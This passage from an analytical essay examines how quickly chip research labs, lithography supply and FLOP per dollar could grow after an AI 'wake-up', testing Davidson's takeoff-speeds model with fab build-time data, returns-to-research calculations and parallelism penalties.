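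Pilot lines probably need a larger share. The European Commission's *EU invests €700 million in newly opened NanoIC* (2026) puts the cost of NanoIC, a new pilot line at imec, at €2.5 billion. That is about €380,000 per person working at imec, and many of them will never use it. The EU paid €700 million, national and regional governments together paid another €700 million, and ASML and other companies paid the rest.

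### From decision to working laboratory

Most of the evidence on building times comes from chip factories, or fabs. Fabs are much larger than research lines but need the same kinds of clean rooms and machines.

The builder first needs permits. For larger fabs, these can take 12 to 18 months, according to a 2017 report by the US president's science advisers, cited in *Streamlining the Permitting Process for Fab Construction* by CSIS, a Washington policy institute. *What Environmental Regulations Mean for Fab Construction*, also from CSIS, identifies air-pollution permits as the main cause of delay. A government that wanted chip research urgently could shorten permitting more easily than any other step.

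VerWey (2021), in *No Permits, No Fabs*, found that 635 new fabs built between 1990 and 2020 took an average of 682 days, or just under two years, to go from the start of construction to the start of production, not counting permits.

| Region | Average, 1990–2020 | Average, 2010–20 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 584 days | – |
| South Korea | 620 days | – |
| Taiwan | 654 days | 642 days |
| Europe and Middle East | 690 days | – |
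| China | 701 days | 675 days |
| Americas | 736 days | 918 days (US only) |
| South-East Asia | 781 days | – |

US fabs took 38% longer to build in the 2010s than in the 1990s. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* cites figures from the engineering company Exyte that put construction, including permits and design, at about 38 months in the United States and 19 in Taiwan. Exyte attributes the difference to slower American permitting and to American builders not working around the clock. McKinsey's *Semiconductor fabs* adds that few US builders have experience with such projects.

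These differences suggest that some of the delay is avoidable. If every country built as fast as Taiwan, a new site would take more than a year and a half rather than three or four years. VerWey's figures leave out extensions to existing fabs, which may be quicker to build because the site already has power, water and staff.

VerWey estimates that the building accounts for 20 to 40% of the capital cost of a new fab, with most of the rest going on machines. Shipping one of the most advanced scanners, which print with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, takes 40 freight containers, 20 trucks and three cargo planes. Engineers then have to assemble it, connect it to the rest of the line, and qualify it (check that it works reliably enough to use).

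At the research centre imec, the NanoIC pilot line is expected to take about two and a half years to get from announcement to a working state-of-the-art scanner, even though imec already had a clean room, experienced staff and close ties to the scanner's manufacturer, ASML. Imec announced in May 2024 that it would host the line, and opened a 2,000 m² clean-room extension for it 21 months later, according to *Imec inaugurates NanoIC pilot line, accelerating innovation in sub-2nm systems-on-chip* (2026). The extension opened without its most advanced scanner, which was due in March 2026, a year after imec and ASML had agreed on it and six months after imec began preparing the clean room. *Imec receives the world's most advanced High NA EUV system* gives the fourth quarter of 2026 as the expected date for full qualification.

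The full expansion will take longer. Imec plans to add about 100 machines to the existing line and then connect it to a new building, which should be ready by 2028 according to All About Industries' *NanoIC pilot line on the Imec campus in Leuven officially opened*. The building will add 4,000 m² of clean room to imec's current 12,000 m². If the 12,000 includes the recent extension, imec's clean rooms will have grown from 10,000 to 16,000 m² in about four years, or 12% a year. Floor space is a crude measure, since better machines could make each square metre more useful. But imec is one of the world's leading chip research centres, with generous public money and eager industrial partners, and its space is still growing more slowly than 17% a year.

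Sharing facilities can make up for some of the delay. More than 600 companies work with imec, so a single pilot line can serve many firms that would otherwise each need their own. ASML (2024) announced in June that it and imec had opened a laboratory in Veldhoven, in the Netherlands, where chip makers and their suppliers could use the first prototype of its newest scanner. The laboratory had taken years to build, but once it opened, outside companies could start experiments without waiting for a scanner of their own. Imec is keeping the laboratory open while engineers qualify a scanner in Leuven. Once governments and firms push hard on AI, though, companies might be less willing to share, and each would want more time on the machine.

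### The supply of lithography machines

ASML is the only company that makes EUV scanners. It recorded sales of 48 in 2025, up from 44 the year before. Four of the 48 were the new High-NA model, which uses wider optics to print finer patterns. Process researchers need this model to develop the chips of the 2030s.

Production has since sped up. *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports sales of 17 EUV scanners for €4.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about €240 million each. ASML averaged 12 a quarter in 2025. *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the company planned to raise capacity by 30% in 2027 and possibly by another 30% in 2028. Growth of 30% a year is equivalent to a continuous rate of 26% a year.

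According to the International Business Times' *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030* (2026), ASML expects demand to exceed its planned supply in both 2027 and 2028, and some customers are already asking about machines for 2029 and 2030. A laboratory that ordered a scanner today would join a long queue.

The number of machines sold understates how fast production capacity is growing, because newer machines process more wafers an hour. Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript*, from an ASML call with investors, shows that most of the ordinary EUV scanners sold in 2025 could print 220 wafers an hour, compared with 160 for the previous model. For a chip factory, 37% more wafers is nearly as good as 37% more machines. Research benefits less, because a faster scanner can process more test wafers but two laboratories in different countries still need two scanners.

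Research lines and factories need the same machines, and a scanner used for experiments makes no chips to sell. When customers buy every chip a company can make, managers will be tempted to put new scanners into production. The conflict is sharpest for High-NA scanners. Samsung and TSMC both committed to using High-NA machines in the third quarter of 2026, and at the 2025 production rate, each machine that goes to a laboratory is a quarter of annual output.

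On the other hand, research doesn't need many machines. Giving laboratories ten more EUV scanners a year would expand research a lot, but would take only about a fifth of ASML's 2025 output. A government could give laboratories priority for new scanners, or a chip maker could move scanners from its factory to its laboratory. Moving them would be expensive while chips are scarce, but it is the fastest way to get more research equipment, because the machines already exist and the company's engineers know how to run them. The number of scanners available for research therefore depends mainly on companies' priorities.

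### Davidson's estimate for chip production

In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson estimated that the number of chips would grow 22% a year after wake-up. He would have been surprised by growth below 10% or above 40%. Growth above 40% would mean doubling production in under 21 months, which he found hard to believe because chip making is so complicated.

He compared four main sources of evidence:

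| Evidence | Growth per year | Range Davidson took from it |
|---|---|---|
| Semiconductor industry revenue | 6–18% | 5–20% |
| TSMC revenue | 14–29% | 15–30% |
| Wartime munitions output | 20–45% | 20–30% |
| Time to build a fab, 2–5 years | 14–35% | 10–25% |

He gave the industry's revenue the least weight, because weak demand might have held it back. The midpoints of the other three ranges are 22.5%, 25% and 17.5%, which average about 22%. He also considered the market for AI chips, which was growing about 30% a year, but set it aside because AI chips were probably taking over capacity previously used for other chips.

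The building times are most useful for estimating how fast research capital can grow, since laboratories need clean rooms too. Davidson assumed that the number of fabs could double in the time it takes to build one, so two years gives 35% growth and five years gives 14%. This assumption is aggressive, as he acknowledged, because it requires the world to start as many new fabs as it already has, all at once. VerWey's sample averages about 21 new fabs a year over three decades. Semiconductor Digest, citing the trade body SEMI, expected only 18 to begin construction in 2025, during the AI boom. New fabs are often much larger, but the world is still far from building a second fab for every existing one. A small field of research laboratories could come closer to doubling in the time it takes to build one, because it would need far fewer builders and machines.

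TSMC's capital spending matters more here than its revenue. Davidson expected that spending to grow 35% a year from 2018 to 2022, which shows that a chip company with strong demand can buy equipment quickly. But TSMC might have outbid its competitors for some of the equipment, and Davidson doubted that production could grow 30% a year for long unless the company hired faster.

Wartime munitions production is a weak guide to how fast chip facilities can be added. Davidson found that munitions output in the countries that fought in the Second World War mostly grew 20 to 45% a year, and up to 80% in the United States, where munitions started as a smaller share of the economy. Much of this growth came from refitting existing factories, and a car plant cannot be turned into a clean room for advanced chips. Munitions factories can also raise output by adding shifts, whereas fabs already run day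 and night. Davidson acknowledged the refitting problem and that munitions have a much simpler supply chain, but the 20–30% range he took from munitions has the highest midpoint of the three he averaged. Without it, his average would be 20%.

The comparison is weaker still for research. A munitions factory makes large numbers of a product that already works, while a process laboratory may need a machine that exists only as a prototype. The war does show how much a government can speed things up by deciding who gets scarce materials. This could help laboratories more than factories, because laboratories need such a small share of the supply.

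### When researchers arrive before their laboratories

Suppose that after wake-up the number of process researchers grows 25% a year, but their laboratories stay the same size for three years while builders and toolmakers catch up. By then there are 2.1 times as many researchers as at the start. New laboratories then open all at once and bring equipment per researcher back to its starting level.

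Suppose also that people account for 60% of research costs and equipment for 40%. This is a high share for equipment, more suitable for process research than for the whole field. A standard formula for combining the two is:

research = (0.6 × people^ρ + 0.4 × equipment^ρ)^(1/ρ)

People and equipment both start at 1, and ρ measures how easily one can replace the other. At ρ = 1, they are perfect substitutes. As ρ falls towards minus infinity, extra people become useless without extra equipment. The last column of the table shows how much less research gets done over the three years than if laboratories had grown as fast as the number of researchers.

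| How well people replace equipment | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Once laboratories open | Research lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly (ρ = 1) | 1.17 | 1.39 | 1.67 | 2.12 | 13% |
| Moderately (ρ near 0) | 1.16 | 1.35 | 1.57 | 2.12 | 15% |
| Poorly (ρ = –1) | 1.15 | 1.31 | 1.46 | 2.12 | 17% |
| Not at all | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.12 | 33% |

Before the laboratories open, research grows 17% a year in the top row, 15% in the second, 13% in the third, and not at all in the last. Growth falls short of 25% even with perfect substitution, because only part of the input is growing. The first three rates are close, so for a delay of this length it matters little how well people can replace equipment, as long as they can replace some of it.

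Engineers can usually get more research out of the same equipment by planning experiments more carefully, simulating some of them first, or measuring each test wafer more thoroughly. But the gains are limited. With ρ at –1, even an unlimited number of researchers could do at most 2.5 times as much research on the same equipment. Davidson's guess of a hundredfold speed-up from unlimited AI labour is far more optimistic. Chip design may come closer to his guess, and process research to the 2.5-fold limit.

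Growth would also be easy to misread, because research would jump when the laboratories open. In the last row, it more than doubles at once after three years in which the expansion seems to be failing. Spending would rise earlier, since companies pay for much of the building and machinery before anyone can use it. A surge in budgets soon after wake-up would therefore overstate how much equipment researchers had at that point.

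Companies can avoid such a long wait by ordering early. With a three-year delay, a field growing at 17% has to order laboratories for a workforce two-thirds larger than its current one. That investment is risky if the money might run out, as it did after several of the government programmes.

Laboratories would probably keep growing during the first three years after wake-up, because some expansions would already be under way. If researchers grew 17% a year and equipment grew only 4%, the industry's old rate, combined growth in the moderate case would be about 12%. If equipment grew 12% a year, like imec's clean rooms, the combined rate would be 15%. Orders placed at wake-up would start to become working laboratories after about three years, a delay the Full Takeoff Model leaves out. Equipment could then grow faster than 17% a year for a while as it caught up.

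## How more research inputs become better chips

More researchers and laboratories only matter for AI if they make computation cheaper. Davidson connects the two with a semi-endogenous growth model, a standard way for economists to describe how research improves a technology. It treats the quality of today's chips as the product of all the research anyone has done on them so far:

FLOP per dollar = constant × (cumulative research inputs)^r

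The exponent r is called the returns to research. It is the number of times FLOP per dollar doubles when cumulative inputs double once. Davidson's central estimate is 5.2, so doubling cumulative inputs would give buyers about 37 times as much computation for their money. In continuous growth rates, the formula becomes:

growth of FLOP per dollar = r × growth of cumulative inputs

Ideas get harder to find in this semi-endogenous model. Even at a value of 5.2, each doubling of FLOP per dollar takes about 14% more research than the one before, so progress slows unless research keeps growing. In some older growth models, each doubling takes the same amount of research, so a fixed number of researchers could improve chips at a constant rate forever. Davidson considers the semi-endogenous model the best available, but only in the sense that it broadly fits the evidence and has no glaring flaws.

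### Estimating the returns to research

In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson estimates r by dividing past growth in FLOP per dollar by past growth in cumulative inputs.

| Period | Growth of FLOP per dollar | Growth of cumulative inputs | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–2018 | 53% | 7.9% | 6.7 |
| 1970–2008 | 61% | 8.5% | 7.1 |
| 2008–18 | 23% | 5.4% | 4.3 |
| 2006–22, graphics processors (GPUs) | 28% | 5.4% | 5.2 |

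Davidson chose the last row because AI mostly runs on GPUs. The evidence is thinner than the table suggests. The first three rows rely on only three values of FLOP per dollar, for 1970, 2008 and 2018, which he read off an earlier AI forecast. His data on research spending stop in 2015, and he extended them using recent growth rates. He also used the same growth rate for cumulative inputs, 5.4%, in both of the last two rows, although they cover different years. Elsewhere he gives the rate as about 6%, which would lower the GPU estimate to 4.7.

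In the model, slower growth in research explains part of the slowdown in chip progress after 2008. If r had stayed at 7.1, this would have reduced growth in FLOP per dollar from 61% to 38%. Growth actually fell to 23%, so research must also have become less productive than the model predicts, unless the few data points are misleading.

Davidson attributes all growth in FLOP per dollar to research, but some of it comes from factories cutting the cost of making a chip as they produce more of it. This would make his estimate of r too high. On the other hand, engineers' pay has been rising, so his spending figures probably overstate the growth in actual research inputs, in which case r should be higher.

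The value of r also depends on which research one counts. Nvidia's research grew by 14% a year from 2005 to 2021, almost the same period as the GPU data. If its cumulative research grew at the same rate and produced all the progress in GPUs, r is only 2. Applying an r of 5.2, estimated from the whole industry, to the fast growth of AI chip research would therefore greatly exaggerate future progress.

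Davidson's price data end in 2022, and prices since the AI boom began are harder to interpret. *GATE* uses Nvidia's H100 as its benchmark. The chip costs about $30,000 and performs 10^15 operations a second, which works out to roughly 10^18 operations a year per dollar of purchase price. But Nvidia's gross margin is about 75%, so its prices are around four times its production costs. If a company raised its margin from 60% to 75%, its price for the same chip would rise by 60%, which would cancel more than a year and a half of progress at the GPU rate in the table. Davidson ignores such price rises. After wake-up, buyers might see little improvement in FLOP per dollar for a while even if researchers were improving chips quickly.

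The price of a chip also excludes the networks, cooling and power supplies that large AI systems need. If chips make up half the cost of a data centre, doubling their performance per dollar cuts the total cost of computation by only a quarter.

### Why faster research takes years to show

If annual inputs start growing faster, the growth of cumulative inputs speeds up only gradually, because one year's research is small compared with all the research before it. For example, if research has always grown by 5% a year, cumulative inputs equal 20 years of research at the current level. The table shows what happens if annual inputs then start growing at 17% a year, with r at 5.2.

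| Years after the change | Growth of cumulative inputs | Growth of FLOP per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 26% |
| 3 | 7% | 36% |
| 5 | 8% | 44% |
| 10 | 12% | 61% |
| 15 | 14% | 74% |
| 20 | 16% | 82% |
| Eventually | 17% | 88% |

Davidson warns that the lag lasts more than ten years, so his figure of 88% growth in FLOP per dollar, a doubling about every nine months, is not a forecast of what follows wake-up. By the time growth came close to that rate, hardware research would have reached the spending ceiling in his model.

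The lag also means that the AI boom should have had little effect on chips so far. Two years of research growing at 8% instead of 5% would make FLOP per dollar only about 1.5% higher than it would otherwise be.

### Three and ten years after wake-up

The following scenarios are original calculations from the formula and do not come from Davidson's work. They assume that past research equals 20 years of current annual inputs and that r stays at 5.2. For growth of 17% over three years, the steps are:

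research added = (e^(0.17 × 3) − 1) / 0.17 = 3.9 years of current inputs

growth of the total = (20 + 3.9) / 20 = 1.196-fold

growth of FLOP per dollar = 1.196^5.2 = 2.5-fold

The other growth rates in the table are Davidson's rate before wake-up and the low and high ends of his range afterwards. In the last two rows, annual inputs triple immediately and then grow from the higher level.

| Annual research inputs | FLOP per dollar after 3 years | After 10 years |
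|---|---|---|
| No growth | 2.1-fold | 8-fold |
| 5% growth | 2.2-fold | 13-fold |
| 8% growth | 2.3-fold | 19-fold |
| 17% growth | 2.5-fold | 79-fold |
| 35% growth | 3.4-fold | 7,700-fold |
| Tripling, then 5% growth | 7.8-fold | 280-fold |
| Tripling, then 17% growth | 11-fold | 4,100-fold |

Over three years, FLOP per dollar improves by about the same amount whether research grows at 8% or 17%. Even if research stopped growing, FLOP per dollar would still double in that time, because researchers would keep adding to the cumulative total at the current pace. Uncertainty about r matters more. If inputs grow at 17%, FLOP per dollar improves 2.2-fold with an r of 4.3 and 3.3-fold with an r of 6.7.

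An immediate tripling of annual inputs has a much larger effect, because it adds three times as much research from the first day. Without a jump, annual inputs would have to grow at a continuous rate of about 77%, more than twice the top of Davidson's range, to add as much research in three years as a tripling followed by 17% growth.

The growth rate becomes important later. Annual research inputs growing 17% a year from the old level would take about nine years to overtake inputs that tripled and then grew 5% a year. Cumulative inputs, which determine the quality of chips, would take nearly 15 years to catch up.

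### Physical limits

The largest numbers in the table are not forecasts, because r can't stay at 5.2 forever. Physical laws limit how much chips can improve. For example, erasing information releases a minimum amount of heat, signals can't travel faster than light, and the wavelength of light restricts how fine a pattern a lithography machine can print. As chips approach such limits, additional research improves them less and less, and at the limit r would be zero.

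The Full Takeoff Model therefore lowers r as FLOP per dollar rises. *GATE* includes a similar correction, which multiplies the growth of hardware efficiency by the share of the possible improvement that remains:

share remaining = (log of ceiling − log of current level) / (log of ceiling − log of starting level)

Because the formula uses logarithms, each tenfold improvement uses up the same share of the total room for improvement. If the ceiling were 1,000 times today's level, that share would be a third. In the scenarios above, such a ceiling would reduce the ten-year result at 17% growth from 79-fold to about 25-fold. It would barely affect the first few years, reducing the three-year result from 2.5-fold to 2.4-fold.

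The 1,000-fold ceiling is only an illustration. Physical limits apply to quantities such as energy and size, and are hard to translate into a limit on FLOP per dollar, which also depends on manufacturing costs. Davidson didn't examine how much the current kind of chip can still improve. He argues that falling returns already make his model more conservative than extending past trends, and that a new kind of computer might improve faster than today's chips. That is possible, but his data on conventional chips don't show it.

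### When more research in the same year counts for less

The scenarios assume that tripling a year's research inputs triples that year's progress. In practice, teams working at the same time often duplicate each other's work, and some experiments can't start until others have finished. Economists represent this with a parallelism penalty, lambda (λ), and count each year's research as inputs^λ. There is no penalty if λ is 1, but if λ is 0.5, tripling inputs makes progress only 1.7 times as fast.

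*GATE* has both effects in one equation:

growth of hardware efficiency = θ × (hardware efficiency)^(−φ) × (annual research)^λ

Here θ is a constant that converts research into progress, and φ determines how much harder improvements become as chips get better. Summing the improvements over time gives Davidson's formula, with r = 1/φ and each year's inputs raised to the power λ.

When research has grown at a steady rate for a long time, the equation implies:

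growth of FLOP per dollar = r × λ × growth of annual inputs

A history of steady growth is therefore enough to estimate the product of r and λ, but not their separate values. If research grew at 5% a year and FLOP per dollar at 26%, r could be 5.2 with λ at 1 (no penalty), or 10.4 with λ at 0.5. Both versions fit the past equally well and predict 2.2-fold progress over three years if research keeps growing at 5%. Their predictions differ when research suddenly speeds up, as it would after wake-up.

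To recalculate the tripling scenario with λ at 0.5, the starting total has to change as well. The penalty makes past research count as growing at only 2.5% a year, so the total equals 40 years of current research instead of 20. The steps are then:

research added = √3 × (e^(0.085 × 3) − 1) / 0.085 = 5.9 years

growth of the total = (40 + 5.9) / 40 = 1.148-fold

growth of FLOP per dollar = 1.148^10.4 = 4.2-fold

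| Annual research inputs | After 3 years, no penalty | After 3 years, λ = 0.5 | After 10 years, no penalty | After 10 years, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% growth | 2.2-fold | 2.2-fold | 13-fold | 13-fold |
| 17% growth | 2.5-fold | 2.3-fold | 79-fold | 32-fold |
| 35% growth | 3.4-fold | 2.7-fold | 7,700-fold | 220-fold |
| Tripling, then 5% growth | 7.8-fold | 3.7-fold | 280-fold | 64-fold |
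| Tripling, then 17% growth | 11-fold | 4.2-fold | 4,100-fold | 220-fold |

With λ at 0.7 and r at 7.4, tripling research inputs and then growing them by 17% would give a 6-fold improvement after three years. The penalty greatly reduces the benefit of a jump, but over three years, a tripling followed by slow growth still improves chips more than 35% growth without a jump would.

The penalty also lengthens the lag. At λ = 0.5 the lag doubles, so after ten years of 17% growth in research, FLOP per dollar would be growing at 44% a year instead of 61%.

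There is little direct evidence on λ for chips, and Davidson lists how sharply returns diminish when spending rises within a single year as a question that still needs research. The slowdown after 2008 is weak evidence against a low λ. With a severe penalty, FLOP per dollar would have responded slowly when growth in research slowed, but its growth slowed more than the model predicts even with no penalty. A fall in r would explain this just as well.

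The Manhattan Project suggests that some penalty is likely, since building several types of plant at once saved time but may have produced less progress per dollar than trying them in turn. The NIH doubling can't be used to calculate λ, because λ describes the effect of a rise in actual inputs and the number of researchers grew much less than the budget. A λ well below 1 seems reasonable for a sudden tripling, but choosing between 0.5 and 0.7 would be guesswork.

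### From a research result to chips in volume

A better chip design or manufacturing process does nothing for AI until manufacturers can use it to produce chips in large numbers. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* shows the output of hardware research feeding into the simulation's next time step, which leaves out most of the delay between research and mass production.

The delay before research leads to better chips depends on the kind of research. Engineers can manufacture a new chip design on an existing production line, but a new process may need machines that nobody has yet used for mass production, such as imec's newest lithography scanner. If the process also needs a new factory, building it adds about two years, although a company can start before the research is finished.

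If the delay averages three years, chips sold in the first three years after wake-up would reflect research done before it, so FLOP per dollar would rise 2.2-fold over that period in every scenario, even if research inputs had tripled. After six years, with no parallelism penalty, FLOP per dollar would be up 4.8-fold if research inputs had kept growing at 5%, and 24-fold if they had tripled and then grown at 17%.

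Davidson's estimates of r can't be used to detect this delay, because if research grows steadily, its growth rate three years ago was the same as today's. A model with no delay can therefore fit the past well and still predict chip improvements too early after wake-up.

New chips also take time to replace old ones. *GATE* points out that better software can improve every existing chip, whereas hardware research improves only chips bought afterwards. It assumes that the stock of computing hardware loses about 30% of its value or usefulness each year. At that rate, if spending on chips stayed constant, a sudden doubling of FLOP per dollar would take 2.3 years to produce half of its eventual increase in the world's computing power. The wait is shorter when purchases are growing quickly, as they are in 2026, because a larger share of the stock is new.

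### How large a jump is possible

The scenarios support Davidson's worry that the Full Takeoff Model's forecasts are too conservative because they leave out an immediate jump in research. Over a few years, such a jump matters more than the growth rate he estimated. But the jump has to be in people and equipment, not just spending, and much of a suddenly tripled budget would go to higher pay or to machines that arrive years later.

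A tripling of actual inputs across the whole industry is hard to believe. Even at 17% growth, inputs would take more than six years to triple, and that rate already requires chip companies to recruit heavily from other fields. A jump of about 20% is more plausible, since researchers could work longer hours and companies could move some scanners and engineers from factories to laboratories. With no parallelism penalty, a 20% jump followed by 8% growth would raise FLOP per dollar 2.6-fold in three years, slightly more than 17% growth would without a jump. At λ = 0.5, the two gains would be almost equal.

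Research on AI chip design could expand more, because the field is smaller and can hire engineers who design other chips. If this research tripled and then grew 17% a year, chips would improve 7-fold in three years, before any penalty or delay, compared with 2.3-fold if it had kept growing at Nvidia's earlier 14%. Both figures use the Nvidia-based estimate of r = 2 and assume that past research equals about seven years at the current level. The 7-fold figure is probably too optimistic, because it credits designers with gains that also depended on better manufacturing processes. Designers could use up the improvements that existing processes allow long before new processes were ready.

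## What the growth rate does to takeoff forecasts

Hardware research affects takeoff time by increasing FLOP per dollar, which raises the effective compute of the largest training run. Davidson estimates that this compute must grow 10,000-fold during takeoff, but he is very uncertain and considers anything from 10-fold to 100-million-fold plausible.

The evidence for the factor of 10,000 is thin. In the summary Open Philanthropy published, Davidson notes that the language model GPT-3 took about 300 times as much computation to train as its predecessor, GPT-2. He guesses that two more improvements of that size might be enough, which implies a factor of about 100,000. Comparing brain size with ability in humans and other animals suggests a factor of only about 100. An error in this factor could easily change the forecast more than an error in the estimated growth of hardware research.

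### From research growth to takeoff time

Davidson first calculated takeoff time assuming that nobody used the AI systems. The table shows the continuous growth rates he expected after wake-up.

| Factor | Growth per year | What happens later |
|---|---|---|
| Software efficiency | 31% | Stays the same |
| Number of chips made worldwide | 22% | Stays the same |
| FLOP per dollar | About 23% | Rises slowly as research accumulates |
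| Share of the world's chips in the largest training run | 72% | Stops at a cap |

Together, these make the largest run grow about fivefold a year at first. Once one developer can't take a larger share of the world's chips, growth falls to about 2.5-fold a year. Davidson assumes that the rising share accounts for a factor of ten, which leaves a factor of 1,000 for the other three. Growing 1,000-fold at 2.5-fold a year takes about eight years.

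His other methods give quite different results:

| Method | Takeoff time |
|---|---|
| Simple calculation, human investment only | 8 years |
| Full Takeoff Model without AI automation | About 12 years |
| Full Takeoff Model with AI automation | About 5 years |
| Median of 10,000 simulations | About 3 years |

When AI does no work, the full model gives a slower takeoff than the simple calculation because it includes bottlenecks and other complications. The 12-year figure may also be slightly low. A table in the *Takeoff speeds report* gives 14 years for tasks in the whole economy, the usual definition of takeoff, and 12.5 years for tasks in research and development.

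Letting AI do some of the work brings the result down to five years. The simulations then vary the inputs at random and reject combinations that imply AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research. This removes many scenarios with a large difference between partial and full automation, and lowers the median factor from 10,000 to about 2,000. The simulations also allow for research being easier to automate than other work, which shortens takeoff further.

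A tenth of the simulated takeoffs last less than 0.8 years and a tenth last more than 12.5. Davidson's personal estimate has the same median of three years but a wider range, from 0.3 to 20 years, because AI might improve in sudden jumps or run into delays that the model leaves out.

### How much depends on hardware research

The drop from 12 years to five comes from AI automating software research, hardware research and the wider economy all at once, so it doesn't show how much takeoff time depends on the 17% growth rate. The simulations don't isolate that rate's effect either, because they tend to pair fast growth in hardware research with fast growth in other AI investment.

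Davidson also varied the model's inputs one at a time, from a cautious value to an aggressive one. Growth in hardware research isn't among the seven inputs he lists as mattering most for takeoff time. The list doesn't give the size of its effect in years, so the effect could still be moderate. Epoch AI describes the sensitivity analysis on the model's website as "superficial", so the exact ranking deserves little weight.

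The two most important inputs are the compute needed for full automation and how many times larger that is than the compute needed for 20% automation. The parallelism penalty ranks third and applies to both software and hardware research. Physical limits on chips hardly change the results if they are at least 10^25 FLOP per dollar.

The simple calculation gives a rough idea of how the 17% matters when people lead the research. The figures below are original calculations, not results from the full model. They keep Davidson's factor of ten for the rising share of chips and use the formula from the previous section for hardware research:

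10,000 = 10 × e^((software growth + 0.22) × years) × (growth of cumulative research)^5.2

As before, past research equals 20 years of current inputs, and there is no parallelism penalty or manufacturing delay. Software grows at Davidson's rate of 31% in the first two columns of results. In the last column, it triples every year, which is closer to more recent estimates.

| Growth of hardware research | Takeoff begins at wake-up | Takeoff begins five years after wake-up | Takeoff begins at wake-up, faster software |
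|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.7 years | 8.7 years | 4.4 years |
| 8% | 8.4 years | 8.1 years | 4.3 years |
| 17% | 7.5 years | 6.4 years | 4.2 years |
| 35% | 6.0 years | 4.0 years | 3.9 years |

With slow software progress, raising research growth from 5% to 17% shortens takeoff by 1.2 years, or by 2.3 years if research has had five years to accumulate. If software triples every year, the same change shortens takeoff by only about two months. The growth rate therefore matters most in a long takeoff that begins well after wake-up.

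### Growth before takeoff begins

Faster chip research before AI can automate 20% of tasks can bring full automation closer without shortening takeoff. If a burst of research doubles FLOP per dollar and ends before that point, AI reaches both 20% and 100% automation sooner, but effective compute still has to grow 10,000-fold in between. Takeoff might even last slightly longer, because each later year of research adds a smaller fraction to the accumulated total.

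The results for a takeoff that begins five years after wake-up differ only because research doesn't slow down when takeoff begins. By then, the growth of cumulative research has been speeding up for five years, so FLOP per dollar rises faster throughout takeoff.

Spending on training runs shows the same effect more clearly. Davidson estimated that the largest run's share of the world's chips could still rise 1,000- to 10,000-fold when he wrote, but that by 2030 only a 10- to 100-fold rise would remain possible. If developers raised the share as far as possible before takeoff, the other three factors would have to account for the whole 10,000-fold increase. At 2.5-fold a year, that would take about ten years instead of eight, even though full automation would arrive earlier.

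A similar trade-off applies to the AI systems themselves. If 20% automation needs less compute than assumed but full automation needs the same amount, takeoff lasts longer because it starts earlier. Full automation also comes sooner, because useful AI is available earlier to speed up research.

### When AI takes over the research

The 17% loses importance as AI does more of the research. In a simplified version of his model, Davidson combines equipment, people and AI as follows:

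research = equipment^0.3 × people^(0.7 × (1 − f)) × AI^(0.7 × f)

Here f is the share of cognitive research tasks that AI does. The 0.3 is the share of research costs that goes on equipment. AI's contribution to growth is then:

growth from AI = 0.7 × f × growth of effective compute

If effective compute grows at 100% a year and AI does a quarter of the tasks, AI adds 17.5% a year, just above the 17% from people and equipment. Davidson therefore puts the crossover, where AI starts to add more than people and equipment, at about 25% of tasks. For spending on chips, where he gives AI a smaller role, the crossover is at about 45%.

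The crossover comes earlier if human research grows more slowly or effective compute grows faster. The table shows the results of Davidson's formula at other rates. The last column uses a more recent estimate of growth in effective compute, 12-fold a year, which corresponds to a continuous rate of about 250%.

| Growth of people and equipment | Crossover if effective compute grows at 100% | Crossover if it grows at 250% |
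|---|---|---|
| 8% | 11% of tasks | 5% of tasks |
| 10% | 14% | 6% |
| 17% | 24% | 10% |
| 35% | 50% | 20% |

These figures are too low because, in the formula, plentiful AI labour makes up fairly easily for a shortage of people or equipment. Davidson expects bottlenecks to raise the threshold somewhat.

On the other hand, the shares refer to research tasks, which Davidson expects AI to automate earlier than other work. He suggests AI might be able to do 40% of research tasks by the time it can do 20% of tasks in the economy. If so, AI could overtake people as the main source of growth before takeoff begins. The 17% would then matter mostly between wake-up and the start of takeoff, when it affects the date of full automation more than the length of takeoff.

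Davidson's summary also gives a formula for how much automation increases output when AI labour is cheap. Automating a fifth of tasks multiplies output by between 1.25 and 2, and automating half of them multiplies it by between 2 and 8. The same should hold for research if equipment is ignored. Human inputs growing at 17% a year take about four years to double and 12 years to grow eightfold, so AI that does half of the research could add as much as four to 12 years of hiring.

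In the simulations, though, this help comes late. The table shows the median doubling time of FLOP per dollar as full automation approaches.

| Years before full automation | Doubling time of FLOP per dollar |
|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 years |
| 5 | 2.7 years |
| 2 | 1.2 years |
| 1 | 0.3 years |

Five years before full automation, chips are improving at only about 26% a year, the rate Davidson's formula gives for research growing at 5%. Nearly all of the acceleration happens in the last few years, when AI does much of the research.

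Once AI does all of the cognitive work, progress could keep speeding up without more people, because better chips run more AI researchers, who design still better chips. In Davidson's model, this loop accelerates if r multiplied by the cognitive share of research is greater than 1. With an r of about 5 and a share of 0.7, the product is about 3.5. But r may be much lower by then, and factories still have to manufacture each new design before it can run any AI.

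The manufacturing delay makes the last two rows of the table hard to believe. The Full Takeoff Model tracks the stock of existing chips and has an optional delay between designing a chip and making it, which the website version sets to one year. If the real delay averaged three years, as the previous section supposed, a median takeoff would be over before any chip designed during it reached a data centre. AI-led hardware research could still matter a great deal in a ten-year takeoff, or in the years after full automation.

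AI already does some chip design. Google, for example, has used it to arrange the components on several generations of its AI processors. But a tool that helps with one task doesn't automate 25% of hardware research. Tasks are weighted by pay, so developing manufacturing processes makes up much of the total. AI might therefore transform chip design while hardware research as a whole remained well below the crossover.

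### If software improves first

Software progress could speed up well before hardware progress because it needs no new chips. Forethought, a research group that studies rapid AI progress, estimates in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* that software would improve 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–24 once AI fully automated AI research, with a median estimate of eight times. It gives about a 60% chance that progress would then keep accelerating, at least initially.

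With such a speed-up, better chips would add little. Davidson wrote that software efficiency was already doubling about once a year. At eight times that pace, software alone would supply a 10,000-fold increase in about 20 months. If FLOP per dollar grew at 88% a year instead of 26%, that increase would take about two months less. But AI may not fully automate AI research until late in takeoff, so hardware could still matter earlier.

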